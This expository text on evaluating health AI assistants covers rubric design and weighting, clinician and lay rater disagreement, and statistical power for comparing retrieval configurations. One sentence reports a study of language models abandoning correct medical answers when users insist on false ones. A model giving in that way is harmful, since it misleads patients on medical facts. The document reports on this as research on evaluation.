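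Clinicians needed about 18 minutes per rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour. The team could have rubrics for its ten claims in three hours and reuse them on every later configuration. Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics for $0.02 each. In the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other.

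*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared list of criteria instead of a new rubric for each question. A physician-led panel of experts reviewed 4,000 questions that people had asked a personal health assistant and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A language model selects the criteria that apply to each new question. In a comparison with six other experts, the method reached a kappa of 0.787 and an ICC of 0.876, while an existing method based on broad principles reached 0.431 and 0.291. This is a large improvement in agreement, but it does not show that the list contains the right criteria.

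### Errors that nobody foresaw

Experts can write criteria only for the errors they expect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. A model inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and left the rest unchanged. The same grader then scored both versions against the same rubric. The scores were often identical, including in one example where the dose was a hundred times too high.

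Twelve clinical reviewers read 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3 percent of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Most of the planted errors were therefore serious enough to deserve a lower score, though some may have been too minor.

The rubrics worked best when they checked specific facts. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6 to 39 percent. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but only with those types. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some other errors, but it also flagged original answers.

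A rubric can also penalise a good answer. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of decisions about hospital patients, found a few criteria that quoted events from later in the patient's stay, which a reasonable answer could not have mentioned.

A team that uses a rubric should therefore also ask a clinician one open question, such as "Is there anything dangerous here that the list does not cover?" This gives the clinician a chance to catch dangers the rubric omits, though they can still miss some.

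### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose how many points each criterion is worth, and that choice can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a second assistant replies to the ibuprofen claim, "Doctors usually suggest paracetamol first in pregnancy." This reply meets only the criterion worth 4 points, so it scores 4/12 = 0.33, behind the first reply's 0.42. If the author had given that criterion 6 points, the second reply would score 6/14 = 0.43 and the first 5/14 = 0.36. The second reply would then rank higher despite containing no warning, even though every yes-or-no judgment stayed the same.

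Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid such choices by dividing the weight equally at each branch of their tree of criteria. As a result, a criterion counts for less when more criteria share its branch. If a tree has four main branches, and the safety branch has two criteria while the communication branch has ten, each safety criterion counts for 1/8 and each communication criterion for 1/40.

Some researchers treat safety separately. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) divided its criteria into "non-negotiable" steps, such as advising urgent care when it is needed, and "flexible" ones. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), any safety-critical error reduced an answer's score to zero. This prevents a dangerous answer from earning a good score through other criteria, but one mistaken safety mark can also reduce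 a good answer's score to zero.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) instead describes a score that stays at zero until an answer meets a minimum number of criteria. With 30 criteria and a threshold of ten, an answer that meets nine scores zero and one that meets 20 scores 11/21, or 52 percent. An answer that omits an essential warning can still reach the threshold, unless the team checks for that warning separately.

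Length needs a similar decision, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. For *MDIA* (2026), researchers found that answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on HealthBench Professional, and answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

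A 3,000-character answer loses 2.9 points out of 100. The rate in the same report is nearly three times as high for a harder selection of the original HealthBench conversations. The formula penalises a longer answer even when its extra sentences contain a necessary warning, though a shorter answer may well be better for the reader.

The team can check its weights the same way it can check the spacing of its grades, by recomputing the scores with several sets of values that a clinician would accept.

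### How much evidence the criteria add

With ten criteria for each of its ten claims, the team would have 100 yes-or-no marks per configuration, but these would carry much less information than 100 independent observations because one mistake can make an answer fail several criteria. For example, an answer that calls ibuprofen safe throughout pregnancy will fail the criteria about week 20 and the baby's kidneys, and probably the one about safer painkillers.

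A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent marks:

effective number = total marks / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of criteria per answer, and ρ is the correlation between marks on the same answer. If ρ is 0.3, the 100 marks carry as much information as 100/3.7, or about 27, independent marks. Writing twenty criteria per claim instead of ten would raise that number only to 30, while testing twenty claims with ten criteria each would raise it to 54.

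HealthBench results show a similar loss. Inspect Evals calculates uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, which keeps each reply's criteria together. For the 250 conversations in the o3 test, this gave a standard error of 0.021, compared with about 0.010 if the roughly 2,400 criteria were treated as independent. By that rough comparison, ten criteria on one reply provided about as much information as two unrelated ones.

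## The case for treating disagreement as information

When competent people grade a health answer differently, they may have understood the question differently or want different things from the answer, and a single label hides this. Some researchers therefore question whether a yes-or-no criterion has one correct answer, and whether raters who differ are each a little wrong, as people assume when they average grades.

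Suppose a user asks, "Is ibuprofen OK in pregnancy?", and the assistant replies that an occasional tablet early on is unlikely to do harm, and mentions week 20 only in the last line. One clinician pictures a woman who took a tablet in week 8, before she knew she was pregnant, and grades the answer 2. Another pictures a woman with daily back pain in week 30 and grades it 0. Each grade is reasonable for the woman the clinician had in mind, but the average is 1, which neither clinician gave. In the team's 60-document table, the two documents that got a 0 and a 2 have the same average as the six that both raters graded 1. Anyone who looks only at averages will miss the useful finding that the assistant should have asked how far along the pregnancy was.

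People can also read a question the same way but care about different things. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians read 50 clinical cases and tagged whether each possible choice promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Two physicians gave the same tag 59 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527. In 83 percent of the disagreements, one physician had chosen "neutral" and the other had not. In the rest, one thought the choice promoted the value and the other thought it violated it. The physicians mostly differed over whether a value was at stake, and it is hard to call either side mistaken about that.

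### Five experts and ten trial abstracts

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit forums about particular conditions. The experts saw the whole post containing each claim and a short note of the claim's population (who), intervention (which treatment) and outcome (what effect). For each claim, software fetched ten abstracts of randomized trials.

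Five experts graded every abstract as relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant, with separate grades for population, intervention, outcome and overall relevance. An abstract was relevant overall if it could serve as direct evidence for or against the claim, and somewhat relevant if it only allowed an inference. The experts then gave a verdict on the claim, using six labels that ranged from "refutes" to "supports" and included "no relevant abstracts", and wrote a paragraph explaining it.

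The raters worked through twenty claims in three rounds. Between rounds they discussed their disagreements, for four hours in total, and Joseph and colleagues revised the guidelines. Before the last round, the researchers also filtered out claims that no trial could test, rewrote the notes on population, intervention and outcome, and improved the search. Agreement was still low in that round, which covered five claims.

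| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the trial's intervention match the claim? | 0.714 |
| Does its population match? | 0.416 |
| Does its outcome match? | 0.200 |
| Is the abstract relevant overall? | 0.155 |
| Does the abstract support the claim? | 0.170 |
| Verdict on the claim, from the abstracts alone | 0.124 |
| Verdict from the expert's own knowledge (optional) | −0.184 |

Experts can easily tell whether a trial tested pineapple juice, but they find it harder to judge whether a trial that measured one kind of swelling is relevant to a claim about "sinus issues". A single grade for overall relevance combines all such doubts.

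In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert chose "no relevant abstracts", and for three of the five claims all five experts did. Joseph and colleagues argue that trials often cannot answer the questions people ask. In an earlier example, a poster wanted to know whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs, and no trial has tested that. Some trials would be unethical, and others would cost too much for what we would learn from them.

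Vague claims caused much of the remaining disagreement. A poster with ADHD wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others skipping periods. The poster was worried that ADHD medication stopped working for about ten days each month. The experts thought this premise was wrong, but they disagreed about whether it should count against the claim about herbs.

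Even when the meaning is clear, experts can differ about how serious an error is. If the pineapple claim means relief within a few days, it is false. One expert might call that a small inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it dangerous because the reader could put off proper treatment.

In an early round of a study by Joseph and colleagues, experts read the same ten abstracts about prednisone, a steroid, for kidney inflammation in lupus. Their verdicts ranged from support to partial refutation. One expert said that none of the abstracts was relevant because every patient in every trial had received a steroid, so the trials couldn't show its effect. This is a good point about the trials, and an expert who had written "supports" could accept it without changing the label. The researchers report that experts often accepted one another's explanations while still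 disagreeing about the label, so the labels alone made their views look further apart than they were.

The kappas also exaggerate the disagreement, because four fifths of the verdicts had the same label and kappa falls when one label dominates. Two experts who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 65 percent of the time. By the usual formula for several raters, a kappa of 0.124 therefore means that the experts agreed about 69 percent of the time (0.65 + 0.124 × 0.35). That is poor for verdicts on medical claims, but much less alarming than 0.124 sounds.

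The study is better evidence about why experts disagree than about how much they disagree. It covered only five claims, all from the forums on ADHD and cystic fibrosis. The experts were unanimous on three, so all the disagreement about verdicts came from the other two. They also relied on an automatic search, which may have missed useful trials.

### Where HealthBench's physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed a much larger dataset of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who marked whether a reply met one of HealthBench's 34 general criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion, nearly all rated by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of these combinations.

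They then divided the variation in the yes-or-no marks among its sources. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4 percent, and differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, accounted for 15.8 percent. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8 percent.

The 81.8 percent remainder includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement, because the model has no separate term for the case. If one reply warns about week 20 and another does not, every physician may agree on both marks, and the difference is still counted in the remainder.

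The published figures allow a rough split of the variation in physicians' ratings. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22.0 percent of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.110, out of a total variance of 0.181. Differences in physicians' strictness account for 0.004 of the 0.110. The other 0.106, or about 58 percent of the total variance, is disagreement about particular cases. Real differences between cases account for about 23 percent of the total.

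The same figures give an approximate kappa. Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354 of the time:

kappa ≈ 1 − 0.22 / 0.354 = 0.38

This assumes that all the physicians were equally strict, which is close to true. Their agreement beyond chance was a little over a third of the maximum possible, even on criteria that physicians had approved as a group.

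Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict when raters disagree. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply were of very little help. Missing information was a better predictor. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had tagged what made the user's message uncertain.

| The user's message | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
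| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55 (95 percent interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 0.82 to 1.25). When medicine has no settled answer, a reply can say that the evidence is mixed, and two physicians can agree that it was right to say so. But when a question leaves out the stage of pregnancy, one physician may imagine a patient in week 8 and the other a patient in week 30, and they may rate the same reply differently.

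The tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians split. Vague messages may differ from clear ones in other ways. Of all the groups of criteria, physicians split most often on those about whether a reply asked for more context, at 30.0 percent, so some of the effect may come from what they had to judge about vague messages.

Some disagreements are probably noise. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. A team that treats every disagreement as information about the question will misread some that arose only because a rater was tired.

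### Clinicians and lay people

Swapping one physician for another changed little on average in HealthBench. Swapping a physician for a patient can change a good deal more.

Lay people are poor judges of whether a medical answer is correct. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed online participants answers to medical questions, written either by doctors on a telemedicine site or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians had already sorted the GPT-3 answers into high and low accuracy. Participants who did not know the source called 95 percent of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87 percent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 percent of the doctors'. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered the doctors' validity ratings. The low-accuracy group included many answers that physicians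 had marked "maybe", but participants still hardly distinguished between two groups that physicians had separated clearly.

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, gave ChatGPT 100 real questions from a German website and had 64 patients rate how useful and empathetic the answers were. Fifteen specialists, three for each of five fields, rated the same answers and flagged 16 as potentially harmful. The specialists' average rating for correctness was 3.84 out of 5 for the flagged answers and 4.62 for the others. Patients rated the flagged answers about as useful as the others, which Armbruster and colleagues call alarming.

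The 16 answers flagged for harm are less alarming given how little the specialists agreed on them. Fifteen had a flag from only one of the three specialists, and one had flags from two. That makes 17 flags in 300 judgments, or 5.7 percent. If each specialist had flagged 5.7 percent of the answers at random, we would expect about 15 answers with a single flag and one with two. So the specialists agreed about harm no more than chance would predict, and a patient who missed the danger in one of these answers usually agreed with two of the three specialists. The flags may still be right. One concerned the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm raise the risk of cancer, which a single well-informed surgeon might know. The counts can't show whether the flags reflect rare knowledge or noise, so someone has to read the specialists' reasons.

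Lay raters do not always rate chatbot answers highly. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel rated 49 percent of the chatbot's replies about treatment decisions "not" or "slightly" trustworthy, compared with 7 percent of the physicians'. The two did about equally well on requests for general information. In *But it sounded confident*, lay users agreed with one another about accurate advice, but their reactions to inaccurate advice varied widely from one scenario to the next.

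Physicians and patients can reach opposite conclusions on the same scale. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, both groups rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease written by doctors and by ChatGPT. Physicians found the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients found ChatGPT's more accurate. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. Patients felt more empathy in the doctors' answers, while physicians saw no difference. A team should trust the physicians on accuracy and probably the patients on empathy, because the empathy is meant for them.

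Many studies make this kind of comparison impossible by giving each group its own questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers from three chatbots. Only the physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots. But physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. The chatbots may have been equally easy to understand. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so a team that asked only physicians could end up choosing the answers that patients understand least.

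One lay rater is also less reliable than one expert. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support on three qualities, with weighted kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Pairs of lay raters had ICCs of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on the same qualities. Averaging improves reliability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten lay raters with an ICC of 0.27 would have a reliability of 0.79. But the lay average agreed only moderately with the expert average, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, and adding lay raters won't close a gap that comes from lay people and experts wanting different things.

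Experts' ratings can also differ by specialty. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated answers about the disease 4.32 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated the same answers 3.95.

Clinicians should therefore judge whether an answer is correct, whether it leaves out a warning and whether it could do harm, preferably in their own specialty. Patients and other lay people should judge whether they understand it, how its tone feels and whether they could follow its advice. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) describes a study that divided the work roughly this way but also asked patients whether they would trust each answer. Trust ratings help predict what readers will believe, and a team should worry when trust is high and the clinicians' safety ratings are low. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*,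 a review, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with greater potential for harm.

Clinicians and users can each judge part of an answer's relevance. Degachi, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare*, interviewed eleven Dutch health professionals about what they would look for in a health assistant. The professionals considered an answer relevant if it fitted the user's income, location and way of life. A clinician can say whether an answer suits week 30 of pregnancy, but only the reader knows whether she can afford the physiotherapy it recommends. Degachi and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed only professionals and so learned little about what users need.

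### The developer still has to choose

A developer can act on rater disagreement in several ways and still decide which configuration to ship. I agree that the developer has to ship just one, and that knowing raters disagree for good reasons is not enough to determine whether A or B is better. I also agree that "reasonable people differ" can become an excuse for never deciding.

One way to treat disagreement as information is to publish the spread of the grades next to the average. A configuration that gets many zeros and many twos may serve one kind of patient well and another badly. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), several physicians labelled each answer, which settled most labels and kept a record of the disagreements. However, grading the same answer twice takes time that could have gone to a new claim.

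The team can also clarify vague claims before anyone rates them. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this by adding details about the user, such as high blood pressure, to general questions like "Is coffee good for you?" Three people compared two models' answers to each question, and the researchers measured the share who sided with the majority. Adding context raised this share by 3 to 9 percentage points across three pairs of models, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. Agreement was weak throughout, at 66 to 71 percent without context and 71 to 76 percent with it. Three people choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would average 63 percent.

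Context also changed which model raters preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent, with ties counted separately. When both the models and the raters had the context, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53 to 33 percent. When only the raters had it, they still preferred Gemini. Most of the reversal therefore came from the models writing different answers, so a team that adds details to its claims is partly running a different test.

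Adding "I am 30 weeks pregnant and have back pain" would fix the ibuprofen question. The team can find the claims that need such detail by sorting its 18 split documents by claim. If 12 of them belong to two claims, those claims are probably vague. If they are spread evenly over all ten claims, the definition of "partly relevant" is more likely the cause. But real users will still type vague questions, and a test without any can't show whether the assistant asks for missing details. The professionals whom Degachi and colleagues interviewed wanted an assistant that asks, and one complained that the prototype had not asked the child's age. A sensible test would keep a few vague claims and have raters judge whether the assistant asks the right question.

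The team should analyse clinicians' and patients' ratings separately because the two groups may prefer different answers. For example, when both grade the answers' helpfulness from 0 to 2, clinicians might prefer A and patients B.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' average | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Patients' average | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Everyone, with 2 clinicians and 6 patients | 1.38 | 1.53 |
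| Everyone, with 6 clinicians and 2 patients | 1.53 | 1.38 |

The pooled average favors whichever configuration the larger group prefers, so the result depends on how many people the team recruits from each group. With separate averages, the team can see that it has to choose, and it can set a rule for choosing before the ratings come in. For example, it might require that clinicians rate B at least as safe as A and, if they do, choose the configuration that patients rate as clearer.

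## How many claims a comparison needs

Before the team applies any rule for choosing between A and B, it has to find out whether B's lead of 0.30 is larger than chance would explain. Each configuration has six grades per claim, so the gap between their average grades on one claim is always a multiple of a sixth of a point.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
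| B minus A, in sixths of a point | 5 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 7 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

B did better on five claims, A on three, and they tied on two. The differences average 1.8 sixths, or 0.30. Without claim 6, the lead would drop to 0.20.

### Testing B against A

A paired test uses only these ten differences. A hard claim lowers both configurations' grades, so its difficulty cancels out when the team subtracts one grade from the other.

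The differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, twice the average gap. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.19. For ten observations, a 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.13 to 0.73, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better.

The p-value is the probability that two equally good configurations would produce a gap at least this large. If A and B were equally good, each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. The eight non-zero differences allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, and 42 of those give a gap of 0.30 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 42/256 = 0.16. The usual paired t-test gives 0.15.

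Other tests give different p-values on the same ten numbers. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives about 0.09, and the sign test, with B winning five claims to A's three, gives 0.73. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* found both the sign test and the signed-rank test more powerful than the t-test on search results, so a team could justify any of them. The team should choose its test, like its agreement coefficient, before anyone grades a document. All the tests except the sign test also assume that the steps of the rating scale are equal.

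### Why 120 ratings are not 120 observations

Evaluators often compare two average scores with a formula that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out for tests with many questions:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

Suppose the team uses this formula but mistakenly counts ratings instead of claims. A's 60 ratings have a standard error of 0.098 and B's have 0.081, which combine to 0.127. The gap is 2.4 standard errors, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55, and p is about 0.02, so the team would announce that B is better.

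This is wrong because ratings of the same claim, like rubric marks on the same answer, tend to rise and fall together. If B's rephrased query happened to find good studies for claim 6, that one search raised all six of B's ratings for that claim. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. If the same two raters graded every document again the next day, the team would have 240 ratings and a miscalculated standard error of 0.09, but it would know nothing more about how B handles an eleventh claim.

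The design effect is the true variance of the result divided by the variance that independent ratings would give. Here it is (0.19/0.127)², or about 2.2, so the 120 ratings are equivalent to a little over 50 independent ones.

The miscalculated standard error is a third too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The remedy is to compute one difference per claim or, as for kappa, to resample whole claims. Resampling still underestimates uncertainty when there are few clusters, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), so with ten claims the paired t-test is safer.

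Health researchers also count related results as independent when they plan studies. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* calculated that it needed 70 answers and collected 75, but these were five chatbots' answers to the same 15 questions. The paper acknowledges that it had only 15 independent questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, planned the number of paired results and ran 468 per model. Those came from 36 tasks, each repeated 13 times, and the paper concedes that no calculation had set the number of tasks.

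Other studies count the correct unit, which is the question or the patient profile. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* treated its 220 answers about vitamin D deficiency in children as 44 sets, one per question. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* planned its sample size in patient profiles and used 30, more than the 24 it needed.

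### The smallest difference a test can find

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would find significant in, say, 80 percent of repetitions. For a paired test it is approximately

minimum detectable difference = (t₁ + t₂) × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of claims, t₁ is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to count as significant, and t₂ is the extra margin needed to get a significant result 80 percent of the time. With ten claims, t₁ is 2.26 and t₂ is 0.88, so the minimum detectable difference is (2.26 + 0.88) × 0.19, or about 0.60. Configuration A averages 1.37, so B would need a true average of about 1.97 out of a possible 2 for the team to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

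The table shows what more claims would buy if the standard deviation stayed at 0.60 and two raters each graded 50 documents an hour.

| Claims | Minimum detectable difference | Ratings | Hours per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 300 | 3 |
| 34 | 0.30 | 408 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 600 | 6 |
| 130 | 0.15 | 1,560 | 16 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 2,400 | 24 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many claims. Some teams use a language model to grade the extra claims, which introduces other problems.

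If B is truly better by 0.30, a ten-claim test has only about a 29 percent chance of a significant result. With ten claims, only a measured gap of about 0.43 or more is significant, so a team that reported only significant results would overstate the true gap by 40 percent or more.

The figure of 34 claims is rough because the team estimated the standard deviation behind it from only ten numbers. The 95 percent interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.41 to 1.10, so the number of claims needed to detect a difference of 0.30 runs from about 17 to about 107. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Statistical Power in Retrieval Experimentation*, deal with this by adding questions in stages until the test is powerful enough. A team using this method should base the decision to stop on the standard deviation. If the team checks the p-value after each batch and stops once it drops below 0.05,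 it will find false differences far more than 5 percent of the time.

The team should also plan for the smallest gap that would change its decision, rather than for 0.30 just because it measured that gap. If B costs twice as much to run, an improvement of 0.15 may not be worth detecting.

Many tests of health AI are about as small as the team's. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* used 12 cases for each of two diseases to test whether telling a model to play a male or female doctor changes its diagnoses. The researchers estimate they would have needed 50 to 100 cases per disease to measure the effect or rule it out.

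### What search researchers advise

Search researchers have argued for fifty years about how many questions a comparison needs. *A few good topics* quotes advice from 1976 that fewer than 75 are of little use, 250 are usually acceptable and 1,000 are sometimes necessary. The TREC contests settled on 50. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (2000), Buckley and Voorhees supported using at least 25 and considered 50 better.

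Later estimates, which Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues review in *Fewer Topics?*, are higher. Using power calculations like the one above, Webber and colleagues put the number at nearly 150, and Tetsuya Sakai put it at around 200 or more.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because it takes more questions to tell two systems apart when they are similar, as a 2006 study by Carterette and colleagues confirmed. In the team's own table, 25 claims are enough to detect a gap of 0.35, but 200 are not enough to detect a gap of 0.10.

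The number of claims needed also depends on the score. Buckley and Voorhees warned that scoring only the top ten documents requires many more than 50 questions, unless the gap between systems is very large. The team scores only three documents per claim, so it probably can't rely on the traditional 50.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) compared pairs of TREC systems on one set of questions and checked how often a different set of the same size led to a different conclusion, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. They tested sets of up to 25 questions and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were higher than they had expected.

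Which questions a team picks can matter as much as how many. Roitero and colleagues searched existing collections for the subsets of questions that best and worst reproduced the full set's ranking of systems. Small, well-chosen subsets came close to the full ranking. However, in a collection of 1,153 questions they also found a subset of about 500 whose ranking was unrelated to the full one. A random draw would almost never produce such a bad subset, but a team that picks its own claims isn't drawing at random. If the developer who wrote B's rephrasing step also writes the claims, those claims may all be of the kind that rephrasing helps.

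### Where extra ratings help

With more money, the team could hire more raters, have them grade more documents per claim, or test more claims. Let n be the number of claims, k the number of documents each configuration fetches per claim, and r the number of raters. The earlier formula for the variance of the average gap then expands to

(2a + 2b/k + 2c/(k × r)) / n

The term a is how much a configuration's quality varies from claim to claim, beyond the difficulty that both configurations share. For example, rephrasing might help with vague claims and hurt with precise ones. The term b is how much documents for the same claim vary, and c is the noise in a single rating. Each term counts twice because there are two configurations. With assumed values of a = 0.10, b = 0.15 and c = 0.20, the team's design has a standard error of 0.19, close to the measured one.

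| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, three documents, two raters | 120 | 0.19 |
| Ten raters instead of two | 600 | 0.18 |
| Ten documents instead of three | 400 | 0.16 |
| Thirty claims instead of ten | 360 | 0.11 |

Adding raters reduces only the last term, which was already the smallest. The standard error would still be 0.17 with an unlimited number of raters and 0.14 with an unlimited number of documents. Adding claims reduces every term. With one rater on each of twenty claims, the design that search researchers prefer, the original 120 ratings would give a standard error of 0.15.

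The value of *a* matters most, and a team can easily misjudge it from published figures. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, put 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer to six assistants. Differences between questions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in accuracy scores. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, used 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions to test when five models abandon a correct answer because the user insists on a false one. When the user pushed back after a first answer, the odds of a model giving in were about 16 times as high for a question that tended to make models give in as for an average question. They were 5.6 times as high for a model that tended to give in as for an average model.

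Much of that variation cancels in a paired comparison, so only the part that affects A and B differently belongs in a. The full variation matters when estimating how often a single assistant fails, because a different set of questions could give a very different rate.

Organisers of search contests have made the choice that the arithmetic suggests. In the contest that *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence of an answer, but the organisers had judges check only the first so that they could cover more topics. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that is consistent with this choice. Under certain assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

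*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), by contrast, found that p-values rise once the analysis accounts for differences between raters, and that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach significance. Part of that work used ratings of toxic language, on which people differ for personal reasons, and it relied on measures that compare the whole spread of ratings. Its findings would apply similarly to a team studying disagreement between patients. For the average relevance of documents, the case for more raters is weak. Even if c were twice as large, going from two raters to ten would reduce the standard error only from 0.21 to 0.18.

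A better objection is that new claims take time to prepare. Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2017), in *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation*, note that NIST traditionally spent about four hours developing each question, compared with the five minutes assumed in an earlier comparison. They also cite evidence that judges sped up from 15 seconds per document to 9 as they read more documents on one topic. When they accounted for preparation time and judging speed and selected questions carefully, it was often better to judge fewer questions in more depth. When preparing a question took five minutes or less, it was better to cover many questions.

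The team can do the same calculation. At 50 documents an hour, one rater needs about 7 minutes for the six documents on a claim. Using the assumed values above, a second rater is worth the time only if a new claim takes more than about 32 minutes to prepare. Copying a claim from users' messages takes much less, and even writing a detailed rubric took the clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues only about 18 minutes. The team would still want a second rater on some of the documents, because it can't measure agreement with only one.

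### Three health studies of different shapes

Recent health studies spend their raters' time very differently.

| Study | Cases or questions | Sources compared | Answers per source to each question | Raters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDTD-Agent | 1 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| Guideline questions | 50 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| *BMJ Open* audit | 50 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

*CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a diabetes assistant of the same name. Thirty senior doctors rated six care plans for the same patient on eight qualities. The assistant wrote one plan, three general chatbots wrote one each, and two physicians wrote the other two. On safety, the assistant averaged 4.33 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 2.73, a gap of 1.60 with an interval from 1.32 to 1.88.

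That interval describes how much the gap might change if thirty other doctors rated the same six texts. It does not cover how the assistant would do with another patient, or with the same patient on a second attempt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts added ratings but not cases. In the running example, thirty raters on a single claim would produce 180 ratings and a standard error of 0.55, nearly three times that of the team's cheaper design. The team couldn't estimate that standard error from its data, because one claim provides no information about how claims vary. The thirty-doctor average reached a reliability of 0.990 on one quality, but that doesn't show how much results vary between cases.

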